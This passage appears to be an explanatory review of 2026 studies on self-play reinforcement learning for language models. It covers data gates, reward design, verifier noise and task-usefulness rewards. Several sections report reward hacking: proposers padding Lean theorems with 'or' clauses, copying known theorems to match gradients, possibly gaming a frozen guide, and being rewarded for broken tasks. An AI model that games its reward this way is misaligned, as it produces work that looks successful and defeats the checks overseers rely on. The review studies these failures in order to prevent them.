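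Pu and colleagues also varied the rewards. The grounded reward is 1 if the solver's answer matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise. With the self-consistency reward, the solver makes 16 attempts, and the reward for each answer is the share of the 16 that agree with it, counting itself. An answer that appears four times gets 0.25, whether or not it is right.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate, estimated from eight fresh attempts. An attempt counts as correct if it matches the program's real output, for a grounded proposer, or the output the proposer claimed, which may be wrong, for an ungrounded one.

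Python itself could cause a collapse, because the model has seen a great deal of it before training, the same value can print in several ways, and some programs behave differently from run to run. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, x and y. For example, the expression MAX(x, SUB(y, x)) gives 3 when x is 3 and y is 5. An expression gives a single whole number, or no value if it divides by zero. Here the gate admits an expression only if it has a value for all 25 combinations of x and y from −2 to 2.

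### Seven combinations of gate and reward

The table gives accuracy on test problems after training. For Python, these are output-prediction problems like the ones in training.

| Data gate | Proposer | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
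| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, all three runs with the gate learned, and all four without it collapsed. This held even though one gated run used the program's real output in neither role's reward and one ungated run used it in both. The same split appeared on two kinds of test problem that the solver hadn't practised: finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program.

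Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse of the grounded solvers to the programs that filled the pool. Suppose a program puts the words "red", "green" and "blue" into a set and turns the set into a list. Python can order the list differently on each run, so there are six possible outputs, and the solver can only guess which one the executor recorded. The reward correctly reflects whether the guess matched the recorded output, but the solver learns nothing about programs from it.

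In the small language, only the runs with a self-consistency solver fell well below the starting score. Runs with grounded solvers stayed near it even without a gate, because an expression can't have two different values. The researchers say the language's design provides the same protection as a gate. That is a fair reading, but it means their broadest claim, that no reward is enough without a gate, holds for Python but not for the small language.

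Results from the small language are weaker evidence that gated runs learn. Each test used 150 problems, so a score of 0.53 is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The gated runs ended only 7 to 10 points higher, and one ungated run with a grounded solver came close to them at 0.58.

### Sixteen identical wrong answers

A solver rewarded for self-consistency can collapse even when every task has a single correct answer. If all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, each earns the full reward of 1, and training can no longer correct the mistake, as with majority voting.

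Training also moves the solver towards this state. The table applies the agreement reward to the 16 answers from the majority-vote example:

| Answer | Attempts | Reward for each | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake | 10 | 0.625 | +0.75 |
| Correct answer | 4 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| Other mistakes | 2 | 0.0625 | −1.82 |

The shared mistake again becomes more common and the correct answer rarer.

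Pu and colleagues track this during training with what they call the intrinsic-grounded gap, the solver's average self-consistency reward minus its true accuracy. In both ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the gap rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver's attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. With the gate on and an ungrounded proposer, the gap stayed near zero.

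The gap shows that the gate prevented false agreement, but not how. One likely explanation is that the gate removes invalid tasks, which can reward the solver for agreement even when no answer is correct. The expression DIV(x, SUB(y, y)) divides by zero for every input, so it has no correct answer. If the solver always answers 0, it still earns the full reward, and updates from many such tasks could teach it to answer 0 to everything. The gate rejects this expression. The paper doesn't test this explanation or give examples of the collapsed solvers' answers.

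### A proposer that knows the truth

In the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the solver collapsed sooner when the proposer was grounded, a result the researchers call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. In their explanation, a proposer with access to the real output writes clean, well-structured programs, on which a solver's attempts converge easily. Since the solver's reward depends only on agreement, it reaches full agreement faster on these programs, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

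That explanation is hard to reconcile with another in the same paper, where Pu and colleagues say that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. If so, a proposer that wrote cleaner programs should have slowed the collapse.

The proposer's reward is another possible explanation. Suppose six of the eight fresh attempts at a task give the same wrong answer and two are correct. The solve rate is 25%, so a grounded proposer earns 0.75. On a task where six attempts are correct, it earns only 0.25. The proposer therefore learns to write tasks on which the solver's most common answer is wrong, which is where a self-consistency reward does the most damage. An ungrounded proposer targets these tasks less accurately, because it compares the attempts with its own claim, which is sometimes wrong too. The proposer's reward can't be the full explanation, though, because the gated run with the same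 pair of rewards gave the proposer the same incentive and still reached 0.67.

The evidence for the paradox is also weak. It is based on how quickly two runs collapsed, and the paper reports no repeats with different random seeds. Both runs ended near zero in Python. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18, so the final scores there don't show that a grounded proposer does more harm.

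### Letting some invalid tasks through

To test how strict the gate has to be, Pu and colleagues admitted every valid program to the pool and each invalid one with a fixed probability, the leak rate. They trained one Python run at each of seven leak rates from 0 to 100%, all with an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistency solver.

At the smallest leak, where the gate admitted 5% of invalid tasks, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the output-prediction test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak of 20% and dropped to 0.004 at 40%. The collapse therefore begins somewhere between 20% and 40%, but there were no runs at rates in between.

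A broader score, which averaged output prediction with easier and less closely related problems, ended below its starting value of 0.313 only at a leak of 70%. At a leak of 40% it was 0.329, so someone watching only for a fall below the starting score would have missed the collapse. Comparing the run with the strictly gated one, which reached 0.619, would have revealed it.

The leak rate is the share of invalid proposals that the gate admits, which can differ greatly from the share of invalid tasks in the pool. If half of all proposals are invalid and no other filter applies, a 5% leak rate makes about 5% of admitted tasks invalid. If nine in ten proposals are invalid, the same leak rate makes 31% of admitted tasks invalid. A proposer that learns to write more invalid tasks can therefore contaminate the pool further even if the gate doesn't change.

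To test whether a leak is harmless once the solver has stabilised, the researchers ran a follow-up in which the gate was strict for the first 150 steps and then leaked 5%. This run kept pace with the strict one until step 400, but its accuracy was 0.420 at step 450, against 0.674 for the strict run, and 0.481 at step 500, against 0.686. They conclude that relaxing the gate doesn't help even late in training.

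This result is hard to reconcile with the first set of runs, in which a 5% leak from the start lowered performance by less than one point. Either a late leak does more harm than an early one, which would be surprising, or results vary a lot from run to run. If they do, the boundary between 20% and 40% is also less certain than it looks, because each leak rate had only one run.

### Running out of new tasks

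Improvement can stall even with strict gating. Late in the strict run of the leak experiment, only about 7 in 1,000 proposals entered the pool. In the run with the gate on and both rewards grounded, the solver improved quickly until about step 160, while the proposer supplied new problems. It then improved more slowly until about step 440, mostly by practising old problems from the pool, and stagnated after that.

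Pu and colleagues found no sign that loosening the gate to accept a few bad tasks would bring more variety. The share of proposals that entered the pool stayed flat for leak rates up to 20% and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. They therefore blame a window of suitable difficulty, which the paper doesn't define, rather than the gate, and say that the proposer was running out of new problems at the solver's level. They suggest occasionally adding outside tasks or planning the curriculum differently, while keeping the gate strict.

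The proposer's reward may have contributed to the shortage. It is highest for tasks the solver never gets right, so a proposer that maximizes it will keep writing tasks too hard to fall within any such window.

### Noisy rewards on a fixed set of tasks

Experiments without a proposer had suggested that training can survive far more error than this. Rad and colleagues use the letter J for the difference they track, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of flawed answers accepted. If *p* is the probability that the generator answers a question wrongly, their simplest model of GRPO says that

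rate of change of *p* ∝ −(J / σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, which is why its sign decides the direction of learning. Halving J roughly doubles the training needed, according to the researchers, but doesn't change where training ends up.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, flipping the results of a trusted checker at random. The model's accuracy started at about 12.8%. The table gives its average accuracy on other problems over five runs, after two passes through the training data.

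| Correct answers rejected | Flawed answers accepted | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that accepting flawed answers did more harm than rejecting the same share of correct ones. Training was too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

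In the last two rows, a completely uninformative reward left accuracy near its starting point, while a slightly misleading one made it collapse. If programs with unpredictable outputs had only made the reward uninformative in the ungated Python runs, as Pu and colleagues suggest, the accuracy of their grounded solvers should have stayed around 0.14. It fell below 0.01, which suggests that something in the ungated pool was rewarding wrong habits.

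Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested tolerance of verifier noise with Qwen3-8B and 374 basic Python problems. Other papers cite this work for the finding that up to 15% noise reduces performance only slightly. Its revised version reports average scores within one point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above.

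The kind of noise explains much of this tolerance. With probability *p*, the researchers inverted every test result for every answer in a group, which reverses all the advantages. The average update is therefore (1 − 2*p*) times the clean one, so at 20% noise it keeps the right direction and 60% of the size. They also redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so a problem graded backwards once would usually be graded correctly the next time.

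Other errors did more harm. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results for 10% of individual answers, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. When a 4-billion-parameter model judged the programs in place of the tests, the best score was only 0.704, and later scores fell while the judge's own scores rose. The researchers say that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

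In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong answers in the key, which do persist. Earlier work had reported that models learn well even from keys that are entirely wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked one such dataset and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on keys made from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with a clean key when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. Using random numbers as the key was much worse and left the model less accurate than before training.

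Even an answer key made entirely of the model's own mistakes didn't cause the kind of collapse seen in ungated self-play. The review by Gupta and Joshi helps explain why. When errors are tied to particular tasks, the generator can't learn to trigger them because it doesn't choose its tasks, so the errors erode accuracy gradually or stay bounded. In self-play, however, the proposer chooses the tasks. If broken programs earn it a high reward, it can write more of them, and an error that would have affected a fixed share of the tasks can affect a growing share.

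Pu and colleagues make a related argument using J, treating the gate as a classifier that accepts every valid task and accepts invalid ones at the leak rate. J is then 1 minus the leak rate. Training collapsed at a leak rate of 40%, even though J was 0.6, well above zero. They infer that self-play tolerates less noise than training on fixed tasks.

The comparison uses J for two different quantities. Rad and colleagues use it to measure how well the reward separates correct answers from flawed ones. In the leak experiment, it measures how well the gate separates valid tasks from invalid ones, while a self-consistency reward scores the answers. That reward can be misleading even on a valid task. In the example with ten identical mistakes, the correct answers earn 0.25 each and the wrong ones average 0.53, so the equivalent of J is −0.28. The original theory would predict a decline on that task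 even if the proposer had no effect.

A model can also collapse at a positive J without self-play. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B, trained on fixed tasks, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, which corresponds to a J of 0.4. Showing that the proposer makes noise worse would require training one solver in self-play and another on a fixed pool with the same share of invalid tasks.

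### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

The evidence for the gate is strong for Python programs. Accuracy was at least 0.67 in every gated run and below 0.01 in every ungated run, a difference too large to be chance variation between runs. The broader claim that the gate matters more than the reward has several weaknesses.

The gate is an external verifier. Two of the gated runs used a self-consistency solver that was trained without correct answers, but a Python executor had already run every program and confirmed that its output was stable. These experiments therefore partly compare using outside evidence to select tasks with using it to score answers. For this kind of task there is little reason not to do both, because running the program to check it also produces the answer. Using that answer to reward the solver gave the best result, 0.71.

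Sound tasks don't always make a self-consistency reward safe either. In the experiments of He and colleagues, training on human-written problems still led to collapse, after about 1,000 steps in the most stable setting. The runs in *Survive or Collapse* lasted at most 700 steps. We can't tell from the experiment whether the gated runs would have collapsed later, or whether predicting a short program's output is easy enough that the most common answer is usually right.

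The range of rewards was also narrow, since both versions of the proposer's reward are highest when no attempt succeeds. Zhao and colleagues designed Absolute Zero's reward to avoid this, and it also deducts a point when the proposer's program fails the validity check. The table applies both rules to eight attempts.

| Task | Correct attempts | Proposer's reward in *Survive or Collapse* | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero |
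|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid program, caught by Absolute Zero's check | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Valid program that is too hard | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Valid program solved once | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Valid program solved half the time | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Valid program that is too easy | 8 | 0 | 0 |

With the gate off, the rule in *Survive or Collapse* gives the proposer the maximum reward for a broken program that nobody can solve. This incentive may cause some of the damage that Pu and colleagues attribute to the missing gate. The gated runs show that the incentive is tolerable when broken programs can't enter the pool. Pu and colleagues didn't test an ungated pool in which the proposer gets no reward for impossible tasks, so their claim that no reward works without a gate covers only the rewards they tried.

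Absolute Zero's reward might not have been enough either. A solver that guesses the order of the three colours is right about one time in six, so the proposer will usually earn close to the maximum under either rule, as it does for other tasks that can only be guessed. Absolute Zero avoids this mainly by running each program twice and using the result both to filter the pool and to penalise the proposer. Its gate and reward depend on the same check, so it makes little sense to rank one above the other.

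The experiments also used a single 4-billion-parameter model. A larger model might write fewer broken programs, which would make the gate less important, or it might find subtler ways to pass the gate. The researchers did not test one of the eight combinations, a gated run with an ungrounded proposer and a grounded solver, though nothing in the other results suggests it would have failed.

The finding is hardest to apply where a gate would be most useful. Running a program twice takes little compute, but no comparable test can determine whether a mathematics question in ordinary language has exactly one answer. R-Zero's filter relies on the solver's own answers, so it can admit tasks on which those answers are misleading.

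## Rewarding the proposer for useful tasks (2026)

A data gate can keep broken programs out of the pool, but it doesn't measure whether a valid task is worth practising. Solve-rate rewards don't either, because two tasks that the solver gets right half the time earn the same reward whatever skills they involve. In 2026 several groups therefore tried rewards and filters that depend on a task's content.

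### Theorems padded with alternatives

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies, using theorems written for the proof checker Lean. Their aim was for a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems. Each round has three steps:

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier.
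2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in no more than half its attempts, and the proposer trains on its own reward.

In one version, the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate. The reward was zero if the solver never proved the theorem or if the solve rate was among the top 30% in the round. Otherwise, it was 1 minus the solve rate. After about 4 million generated answers, the proposer began to write long theorems whose conclusions joined many statements with "or". The share of such conclusions rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's.

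Suppose a target concerns a triangle with sides *a*, *b* and *c*. In an invented example, a degenerate theorem might claim that *a*² + *b*² ≥ 2*ab*, or *a* + *b* = *c*³, or *abc* < 1 and *c* > 7, and so on. A proof needs only one of the alternatives, and the first is true of all real numbers. If the solver often fails because it tries to prove a different alternative, the theorem has a low solve rate and earns a high reward. But the solver is practising how to find the easy part of a cluttered statement, which won't help it prove theorems about triangles.

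### A guide that scores relevance

To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a copy of the starting model that reads the target and the new theorem and gives three scores. Relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. The guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

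but it is never negative, and it is zero whenever complexity is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the solve-rate reward. A simple, relevant lemma with scores of 4, 0 and 0 gets 7 from the guide, so it earns 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 if the solver proves it in two attempts out of eight. The padded triangle theorem gets nothing at any solve rate.

With the guide, conclusions stayed about as short as those of the targets, and few contained "or". The researchers fitted curves to the share of targets solved at least once and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. They estimated a fitting error of 1.1 points by refitting parts of a single run, which leaves out differences between runs. The gap is therefore uncertain, although the guided version was ahead at every stage of training. The unguided proposer supplied many more theorems that the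 solver could prove, but the solver still proved fewer targets.

The degenerate theorems were less useful than the guided ones, but the unguided version still solved more targets than either training on the targets alone or a version whose proposer never learned. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more than the guide. A proposer with neither the unsolved targets nor the guide gave no improvement over training on the targets alone, while the full method's estimated ceiling was about 7% higher.

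The paper also reports that its small model overtook a related model with 671 billion parameters. In that comparison, the large model had four attempts at each theorem, while the small one had trained on the same theorems for 200 rounds and made about 1,600 attempts at each.

The proposer can also stop receiving rewards when the solver's attempts become too similar. Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares answers within a group. The solver's attempts at a theorem became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the result was about the same as with no proposer.

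### If the proposer learns to satisfy the guide

The researchers wrote the guide's instructions by trial and error. During a long test run, they read the generated theorems, looked for flaws and added instructions to score theorems with those flaws lower. The instructions therefore cover the tricks they noticed in that run, and because the guide's weights are frozen, it can't adapt to new ones.

A proposer could exploit this by writing theorems with contradictory assumptions. For example, a short theorem about a triangle could include an assumption that implies *a* > *b* + *c*, which no triangle satisfies. Any conclusion then follows, and Lean will correctly accept a proof. If the solver finds the contradiction in some attempts and the guide misses it, the theorem can earn a high reward even though the solver learns nothing about triangles. Multiplying the two scores blocks some other tricks.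 A near-copy of an unsolved target might get a high relevance score, but the solver would probably fail every attempt, so the copy would earn no reward.

Bailey and colleagues didn't test whether the proposer had learned to game the guide. The guide's scores started high and stayed high, which would also happen if the proposer were exploiting it. The length of the conclusions doesn't show whether gaming occurred either, because the guide directly penalises complex ones. Steady progress on the targets is better evidence that any gaming was limited in this run.

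The researchers expect that harder problems will need a guide that learns, perhaps by rewarding tasks that soon lead to a solved target. They found that the solver trained on more theorems related to a target in the rounds shortly before it proved that target. Useful tasks would produce this pattern, but a solver that was improving for other reasons would also start to prove both the related theorems and the target.

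### Rewarding tasks that move the solver in the right direction

A more direct way to find out whether tasks are useful is to train a copy of the solver on them and test the copy on problems that matter. SOAR does this for groups of tasks, but it requires many extra training runs. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the effect of a single task without training a copy. It uses gradients of the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a correct solution. A gradient lists how much the loss would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly, and training lowers the loss by moving the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient.

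Let *g* be the gradient on a verified solution to the proposed task, and *r* the average gradient on solutions to a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the reference loss by about η × (*g* · *r*), where *g* · *r* is the sum of the products of matching entries. This number also grows with the length of *g*, so the researchers reward only the direction:

reward = (*g* · *r*) / (length of *g* × length of *r*)

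This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The table shows a model with two weights, a reference gradient of (3, 4) and a step size of 0.01. The solver gets each task right in half its attempts.

| Task's gradient | *g* · *r* | Change in reference loss | Solve-rate reward | Cosine reward |
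|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | −0.24 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| (12, 5) | 56 | −0.56 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | +0.25 | 0.5 | −1 |

The solve-rate reward is the same for all four tasks, although training on the last one would make the solver worse at the reference problems. Training on the task with gradient (12, 5) lowers the reference loss most, but only because its gradient is long, and it also moves the weights further in an unrelated direction. In a comparison with one run per reward, the cosine gave better final scores than *g* · *r*.

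The main experiment used the new reward in Absolute Zero's loop with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The reference set contained 32 competition maths problems with correct solutions, which the proposer never saw. The solver practised only on programs. These scores are averages from late in training, over three runs for the solve-rate and cosine rewards and one run for the version with an untrained proposer role.

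| Reward for the proposer | Coding tests | Maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Solve rate | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Cosine | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The cosine reward did better than the solve-rate reward on all eight tests, but the table makes its lead look stronger than it is. On the maths tests, the lead of 2.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.9 between runs. The reference problems also gave the proposer information about competition maths that it didn't get with the solve-rate reward. Computing the gradients made each step about 37% slower, and for the same computing time, the lead was about one point on coding and less than one on maths.

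*CompassPlay* also reports a large advantage over SOAR, but its version of SOAR finished with lower scores than the untrained model. The researchers had no public SOAR code, made five changes to the recipe and ran it only once, so the comparison is weak evidence about SOAR itself.

### When the proposer can see the reference

In a second experiment, on the 3,323 Lean theorems, the researchers had no outside reference solutions. They showed the proposer a theorem the solver had already proved and used the solver's proof as the reference. The easiest way to match that proof's gradient is to submit the same theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies. In an audit of an earlier round, 77.5% were exact copies apart from names and spacing.

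The researchers then multiplied the cosine by a novelty factor, which is 1 minus the share of distinct tokens that appear in both statements. If a proposal and its source use 20 different tokens between them and share 18, the factor is 0.1. Close copies fell to less than 0.5% of eligible proposals. The factor compares only the wording, so a proposer could still restate the same theorem in different words.

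When the reward combined solve rate with the novelty factor, the solver proved 2,031 targets in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under the solve-rate reward alone. It reached 2,010 after 93 rounds and with 40% less computing time, but each method ran only once. Averaged over the rounds measured, the combined reward led to 13.6 more proved targets than the solve-rate reward. Novelty alone led to 7.9 fewer, so rewarding a task for differing from a known theorem isn't enough to make it useful.

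The copying shows why it matters that the 32 maths problems in the first experiment were hidden from the proposer. But using outside problems also means that the loop now needs human data. Whoever picks the problems decides what counts as useful, and a task that teaches a skill missing from the set may earn nothing. The ablations, which remove or change parts of the method, don't isolate the effect of the choice of problems, because the versions that used a pool of 128 reference problems instead of the fixed 32 also computed the gradients differently.

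### A filter for ill-posed tasks

Other groups changed how tasks are built and selected. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, gave the proposer a growing library of "skills", each with instructions, examples and a program that checks tasks of one type. The tasks were logic puzzles and tool calls, in which the model has to choose a software function and fill in its inputs. The proposer earns most when the solve rate is one half, as in R-Zero, but it earns this only if the task passes a quality filter. For a tool call written with a skill, the filter has three conditions:

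- The task has the required format.
- The skill's own program accepts it.
- The solver's most common answer over ten attempts matches the proposer's answer.

The last condition removes many tasks with wrong answers, but it also removes hard tasks with correct answers. Suppose the proposer's answer is right, but the solver reaches it only three times and gives the same wrong answer five times. The filter discards the task, though the solver could learn from it. The filter can also accept a wrong answer if the proposer and solver make the same mistake.

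With the full method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60.2 to 66.7 on the tool-call tests. It reached 64.1 using self-play without skills, 64.8 with skills chosen at random, and 64.4 with a library that was never updated. None of the ablations removes only the quality filter, and the self-play without skills also filtered its tasks afterwards. The results support the skill library as a whole but don't show what the filter contributed.

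### Solve-rate bands for optimisation problems

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to planning problems, such as how many tables and chairs a workshop should make from a limited supply of wood. The proposer writes each problem in words, as equations and as code. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, computes the best possible value from the equations. The solver is given only the words and must write equations and code that give the same value.

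The solver first attempts each problem several times. The system discards problems that the solver always or never gets right, and sorts the rest by solve rate into hard (up to 25%), medium (above 25% and up to 75%) and easy (above 75%). The solver's training problems are 50% hard, 30% medium and 20% easy. The system also limits how many problems can have the same type, goal and numbers of variables and constraints.

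The proposer's problem must be solvable, and the proposer gets at most a reduced reward if its code doesn't reproduce Gurobi's value. The reward also rises with the problem's structure, for example when constraints share variables, so that one decision affects another. The system updates its target for this structure using problems in the medium band. The reward doesn't depend directly on the solve rate.

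The full method averaged 81.6% over six tests. This fell to 76.7% when the proposer's reward measured only correctness, to 75.1% without proposer training and to 72.9% without the store of past problems. Removing the store takes away both the examples in the proposer's prompt and the old problems in the solver's training, so it isn't clear which mattered. Training the proposer helped much more here than in Absolute Zero. Jiang and colleagues also report that their structural reward beat one based on solve rate.

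Gurobi can confirm that the equations have a best solution, but not that the written description matches them. If the description omits the limit on wood, a solver that models it correctly will get a different value and lose reward. Discarding problems with a solve rate of zero removes such a task only if none of the solver's attempts happens to include the missing limit.

### Checkpoints inside a task

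A proposer may be unable to predict which long tasks are possible until it has tried them. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the proposer act first and describe the task afterwards. In a simulated house, for example, it might find an apple, heat it and put it on a table. The system saves the final state of the house and any intermediate states that the proposer marks as subtasks. A solver that fails the task still earns a reward equal to the fraction of subtasks it completed.

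This lets the solver learn from tasks that it never finishes. Suppose four attempts at a task with three subtasks complete two, one, one and none of them. If only finishing the task is rewarded, every attempt gets zero and the solver learns nothing from GRPO. If the reward is the fraction of subtasks completed, the attempts get 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

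The table gives success rates for three versions of the method. The first writes tasks without exploring and treats the solver's most common final state as correct.

| Proposer | Household tasks | Science tasks | App tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes tasks without exploring | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Explores first | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| Explores and marks subtasks | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

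The gains are large, but marking subtasks changes both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the finer reward, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The proposer also earns a bonus for each subtask, which could lead it to add pointless ones. In the app environment, the researchers traced which actions affected the final result and found that a larger share did so when the proposer marked subtasks, which is evidence against simple padding, at least in that environment.

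### Narrow, easy, broken or repetitive

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) claim that when no program can check the tasks, proposers favour "structurally clean and familiar tasks" over rarer and more demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. They cite *Writing-Zero*, which is about rewards for writing, and *Magpie*, which generates instructions by prompting models that have already finished training. Output from a finished model can show that its tasks are narrow, but not that self-play made them narrower.

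Their own measurement also involved no training loop in which variety could shrink. They had models write 1,000 requests in each condition and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of request a set contains. Without examples, the two most varied models scored 12.0 and 11.1. Drawing on a whole pool of 175 example instructions raised the score to 29.1, above the pool's own 20.0, so outside examples can evidently broaden what a model proposes.

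Measurements from actual self-play show several different problems:

- **Too easy.** In *Skill Self-Play*, the average solve rate was 0.70 for tasks written without skills in the baseline, compared with 0.57 for tasks written with them.
- **Too hard.** Pu and colleagues suspected that their proposer had run out of tasks at the solver's level, but a low rate of admission to the pool doesn't show whether the rejected tasks were too hard.
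- **Ill-posed.** Self-play without skills couldn't produce valid logic puzzles, so Huang and colleagues had no baseline for them. The models failed at this from the start, which isn't evidence that their tasks deteriorated.
- **Repetitive.** The copied theorems in *CompassPlay* are the clearest case. The long "or" theorems also converged on one form, and a plot of the tool-call tasks written without skills showed them clustered in a few areas.

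The solve rate doesn't measure how easy tasks are to grade, so none of this shows that they became easier to grade. The filter in *Skill Self-Play* somewhat favours tasks on which the solver's answers agree, but the paper doesn't measure whether such tasks became more common.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a March 2026 paper by Liu, Qi and colleagues, argues that more tasks help only if they contain something new that the solver can learn. The unguided proposer in the Lean experiment fits this view, since it supplied more provable theorems but led to less progress. Yu and colleagues also report that repeated self-training on maths slowed down. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, then rose little or fell. They blame accumulated errors in the model's own labels, so this case doesn't show whether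 the slowdown came from a lack of new information or from wrong answers.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* and *CompassPlay* use only Lean proofs, Python programs and maths tests, and the optimisation problems combine equations with code. *Skill Self-Play* includes tool calls and logic puzzles, and *Explorer-Zero* uses three environments, which extend the evidence beyond mathematics and code, but software still checks the results. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play studies and found that they also concentrate on tasks a program can verify.

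For open-ended tasks, a language model would have to judge both the task and the answer. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time, and 75% with a written list of criteria. A guide for such tasks would need written criteria too, and a proposer could learn to exploit anything the criteria left out.
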